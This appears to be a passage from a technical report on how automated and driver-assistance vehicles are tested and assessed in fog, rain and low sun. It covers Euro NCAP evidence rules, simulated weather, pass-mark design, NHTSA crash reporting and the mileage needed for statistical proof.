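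For the rest, carmakers submit their own evidence. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) asks for at least three clips, each three to five seconds long, of the system classifying each kind of road user the carmaker claims it can handle in bad weather, and the same for low sun. The function may lose some performance but must not become fully unavailable. The template also covers how much of the test driving took place on wet or snowy roads and under clear or cloudy skies, but has no line for fog or low sun. Carmakers may leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive.

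Three clips of a system detecting pedestrians in fog show that it can do so, but not how often it fails. A carmaker whose system missed half the pedestrians could still find three successful clips to submit.

Euro NCAP has good reason to be cautious about testing in bad weather, since it can't fairly compare two cars tested in different fog. But its own research gives reason to doubt that fair-weather scores hold in other conditions. Palao and colleagues report that some cars with high scores did much worse when testers added a parked vehicle or a few traffic cones. For 2029 and later, Euro NCAP aims to add weather and lighting to its tests, probably with more simulation and road testing.

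A track study of one production camera and one radar shows how testers could measure the loss of detection in poor conditions. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues used satellite positioning to track the target to within 2 centimetres. They then calculated, for each 10-metre band of distance, the share of readings in which the sensor reported the target. The camera did far worse at night, while the radar's results hardly changed. They left rain, fog and low sun to road tests, but the same calculation would work there.

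### The fog and water-wall video

The best-known public test is a March 2025 video by Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, that compares a Tesla on Autopilot with a Lexus carrying a Luminar lidar system. CleanTechnica's *Lidar vs. Cameras = A Giant Fail For Tesla* (2025) describes the six scenarios. Both cars stopped for a child-sized mannequin in clear air, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Alleged Self-Driving Tech Defeated By YouTuber With Cartoon-Style Foam Wall*. In artificial fog, the Tesla drove through the mannequin and the Lexus stopped. A wall of falling water at first hid the mannequin from the lidar, but the Lexus still stopped in time. Futurism reports that the Tesla failed the water test and also drove through a foam wall painted to look like the road.

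Critics objected that Rober used Autopilot, not FSD. The objection is fair because the two run different software, so the video can't show how FSD would have performed. But FSD might have failed too, since it also relies on cameras.

Jalopnik's remark that the lasers cut through the fog "with no problem" is also overstated. A car travelling at 40 mph that reacts in half a second and brakes hard needs about 32 metres to stop. At an MOR of 50 metres, the lidar in the earlier example reaches 31 to 44 metres, depending on the surface. A lidar could therefore lose most of its range and still pass the test at that speed. The video is best treated as a demonstration that a camera-based system can drive into something a lidar-based one detects. It doesn't give a failure rate for either.

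### Adding weather to recorded data

Software can add fog or snow to recordings made on clear days, so engineers can test the same scene at many densities. For camera images, it uses Koschmieder's law, described earlier. For lidar, the method Panwar and colleagues used weakens each echo. Where the fog's own echo would be stronger, the method replaces the point with a false one nearer the sensor.

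Ikeda and colleagues point out that common lidar simulations use the same fog along every beam. These simulations therefore can't reproduce a fog bank that hides one car and leaves the next one clear, or light that scatters off the fog, hits a car and then returns. The researchers built a simulator that fills the scene with fog of uneven density.

Simulated fog also has to match across the sensors. *S2R-Bench* (2025) pairs real recordings of snow, fog and strong light with simulated versions. It simulates droplets scattered unevenly around the lidar and radar, but adds fog to the camera images with a general image-editing library. If the camera's fog is denser than the lidar's in the same scene, a test of sensor fusion will favour software that gives the lidar more weight.

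Evidence is mixed on how well simulated weather can replace real weather. In *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reproduce how snow and rain change lidar echoes, within limits set by physics, and checked it against real recordings of snow and rain. Object detectors trained on its output performed about as well as those trained on real data. Artificial fog helped much less in the tests by Mohamed and Huang described earlier.

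Both studies concern training. Testing requires more accurate simulated fog, because fog that is somewhat too thick can still produce useful training data but gives the wrong detection range in a test. Before using simulated fog to decide whether a system passes, engineers should check that the system stops detecting a given object at about the same distance as it does in real fog with the same MOR.

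Replaying a recording also cannot show whether the software under test would have stopped the car. If the software brakes earlier than the car did when the recording was made, the remaining images come from places the car would not yet have reached. Engineers need a full driving simulator to test this.

### Supervised driving in real weather

Only road driving combines real droplets, spray, dirt and traffic. Carmakers run these tests with test drivers or with a few instrumented cars in everyday use, and later collect data from customers' cars. The test driver has to intervene before a failure becomes a crash, so engineers often replay the recording in simulation to estimate what the car would have done without the intervention.

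Road testing in bad weather is slow because such weather is rare. If visibility is poor in one of every 500 minutes, as assumed earlier for false alarms, 1,000 hours of driving include only two hours of poor visibility. Teams can drive where bad weather is forecast, but they can't arrange for a pedestrian in dark clothes to step out when the MOR is 80 metres.

Comparing bad weather with clear weather can also mislead when the recordings come from different kinds of road, as they did in K-Radar. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) examines this problem for lidar in snow. Driving the same route in both conditions removes much of the problem.

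### Setting pass marks in advance

A useful test varies the visibility, object, speed and sun angle, and measures detection distance, warning time and the number of false stops. The table gives a small example for dry roads, with pass marks based on the stopping distances worked out earlier.

| Conditions | Object | Speed | Minimum detection distance | Minimum warning time, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
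| Clear, sun behind | Dark stopped car | 80 km/h | 61 m | 4.6 s |
| Fog, MOR 200 m | Dark stopped car | 80 km/h | 61 m | 4.6 s |
| Fog, MOR 50 m | Pedestrian in dark clothes | 50 km/h | 26 m | 4.0 s |
| Clear, sun ahead at 5 degrees | Dark stopped car | 80 km/h | 61 m | 4.6 s |
| Clear, sun ahead at 5 degrees | Pedestrian in dark clothes | 50 km/h | 26 m | 4.0 s |
| Fog, MOR 200 m | None | 80 km/h | No braking | – |
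| Clear, sun ahead at 5 degrees | None | 80 km/h | No braking | – |

The detection distance is calculated for a car that brakes by itself at 5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. On a wet road, the distance for 80 km/h rises to about 82 metres. The car must also stop before reaching the object, since the RAV4 showed that timely detection isn't enough. A Level 2 car that doesn't stop by itself can still pass if it warns the driver early enough. The warning times give the driver three seconds to respond, plus the time needed to stop under hard braking.

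The run in clear weather with the sun behind the car gives a baseline. Without it, a tester might blame fog for a failure that also happens in clear weather, as the Buick's collisions did.

Four runs per row are too few, because a car that fails half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, the car has to pass 59 runs without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The five rows with an object then need 295 runs in total.

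The runs with low sun are slow to collect. At San Francisco's latitude around the equinox, the sun sinks about 12 degrees an hour, so it stays between 4 and 6 degrees above the horizon for only ten minutes. At three runs an evening, the two rows with an object and low sun would take about 40 clear evenings. This may help explain why measurements of glare are scarce.

The rate of false stops has to be measured over distance driven, not over repeated runs. To show with the same confidence that a car makes fewer than one false stop per 1,000 km in fog, testers must drive it about 3,000 km in fog without a false stop. No track team will drive that far, so the rate has to be estimated from road driving or simulation.

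Testers should write down the pass marks, the number of runs and the software version before they start. Otherwise, a company that measures a detection distance of 52 metres in fog may set the pass mark at 50 metres afterwards.

### Weather in the crash reports

The main public source on US crashes involving automation is the data that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. In the files up to June 2025, the weather fields include rain, snow, and fog or smoke, and the lighting field includes dawn or dusk. Like the national crash statistics, the files have no field for glare.

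NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash and give different values, so anyone counting fog crashes has to remove duplicates first.

The crash reporting rules changed on June 16, 2025. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a car needed towing, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. They must still report it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. For driverless systems, a tow is still enough to require a report, according to an NHTSA statement published by omb.report. If a Tesla on FSD and a robotaxi each hit a barrier in fog and need a tow, but no one is hurt and no airbag opens, only the robotaxi's crash has to be reported. A fall in Level 2 reports after that date may therefore result from the rule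 change rather than from improved safety.

Companies may also redact the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was inside its ODD as confidential, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. These fields are among the most useful for understanding weather crashes. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the company considered the fog to be within the car's limits, or whether a later update addressed the failure. Tesla has also had difficulty identifying low-visibility crashes, which adds to the gaps.

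Most importantly, the crash reports come with no count of the miles driven in each kind of weather. A robotaxi company that keeps its cars off the road during storms will have few storm crashes, no matter how well the cars handle rain.

### The study of dawn and dusk crashes

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, tried to make up for the missing mileage data. They matched each of 548 California crashes involving cars with Level 4 systems to five crashes of human-driven cars at the same or a similar place, day of the week and time of day. They then calculated how strongly each condition was associated with crashes of the automated cars.

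The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79) and 0.335 for rain (95% confidence interval 0.195 to 0.577). The usual summary is that automated cars are five times as likely as human drivers to crash at dawn and dusk and a third as likely in rain.

The study compares crashes with other crashes, not with miles driven without a crash, so it doesn't establish that automated cars drive well in rain. The ratio for rain could be low because the cars handle rain well, or because their operators kept them off the road when it rained. Some operators' permits at the time excluded heavy rain.

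Matching by time of day also causes a problem for the dawn and dusk result. A crash at 6:30 p.m. happens in daylight in June and in darkness in December. The light at a given hour depends mostly on the season, which Abdel-Aty and Ding don't list among the factors they matched. If the automated cars drove more in the months when that hour falls at dusk, the ratio would rise without any fault in the sensors. Differences in how companies and police describe the light could have the same effect.

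In the wider, unmatched data, 3.5% of automated crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of human ones, and 11% happened in rain, compared with 5%. Both differences are the reverse of the matched results. The unmatched data include about 1,000 Level 2 crashes, which happened in rain far more often, so these figures don't refute the matched results, but they show how much the answer depends on the method. If 3.5% also held for the 548 matched crashes, the dawn and dusk estimate would be based on about 19 of them.

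Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that cameras and other sensors may adapt too slowly to changing light. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their data include crashes in which a person was driving the automated car. A study by Tu and colleagues, summarised in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automated vehicles*, found that automated test cars adapted poorly to low light. No analysis from 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled the question using crash rates per mile in each kind of weather.

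### How many miles would be enough

Suppose a company wants to show that its cars kill fewer people in fog than the US average for all driving, which was 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. If deaths occur independently at a rate λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is e^(−λm). To rule out a rate of 1.26 or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% at that rate:

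m = ln(20)/λ = 2.996 / (1.26 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 240 million miles

All of those miles have to be in fog, so if fog accounts for 1% of a fleet's driving, the fleet needs to drive 24 billion miles in total. One death raises the requirement to about 380 million miles in fog, and two deaths raise it to 500 million.

Waymo's recall in spring 2026 covered 3,791 vehicles. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, 1% of them in fog, the fleet would drive 1.9 million miles a year in fog and need about 125 years to collect enough. The software would change many times over those years, so the early miles would no longer be good evidence of how the cars on the road perform.

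People probably die at a higher rate per mile in fog than in clear air, so a company should compare its cars with the rate in fog rather than the average for all driving. If the rate in fog were three times the average, 80 million miles without a death would be enough. The true rate is unknown because nobody measures how far people drive in fog.

Less serious crashes are more frequent, so a change in their rate can be detected in fewer miles. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite Kalra and Paddock's figure of 382 crashes of all kinds per 100 million miles. Showing that automated cars crash 20% less often than that in fog would take about 14 million foggy miles, compared with 4.3 billion to show a 20% reduction in deaths. At 1.9 million foggy miles a year, the fleet above would need seven or eight years to drive the 14 million. Waymo's cars have measured visibility as they drive since 2022, so the company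 could already publish its mileage and crashes for each range of visibility.
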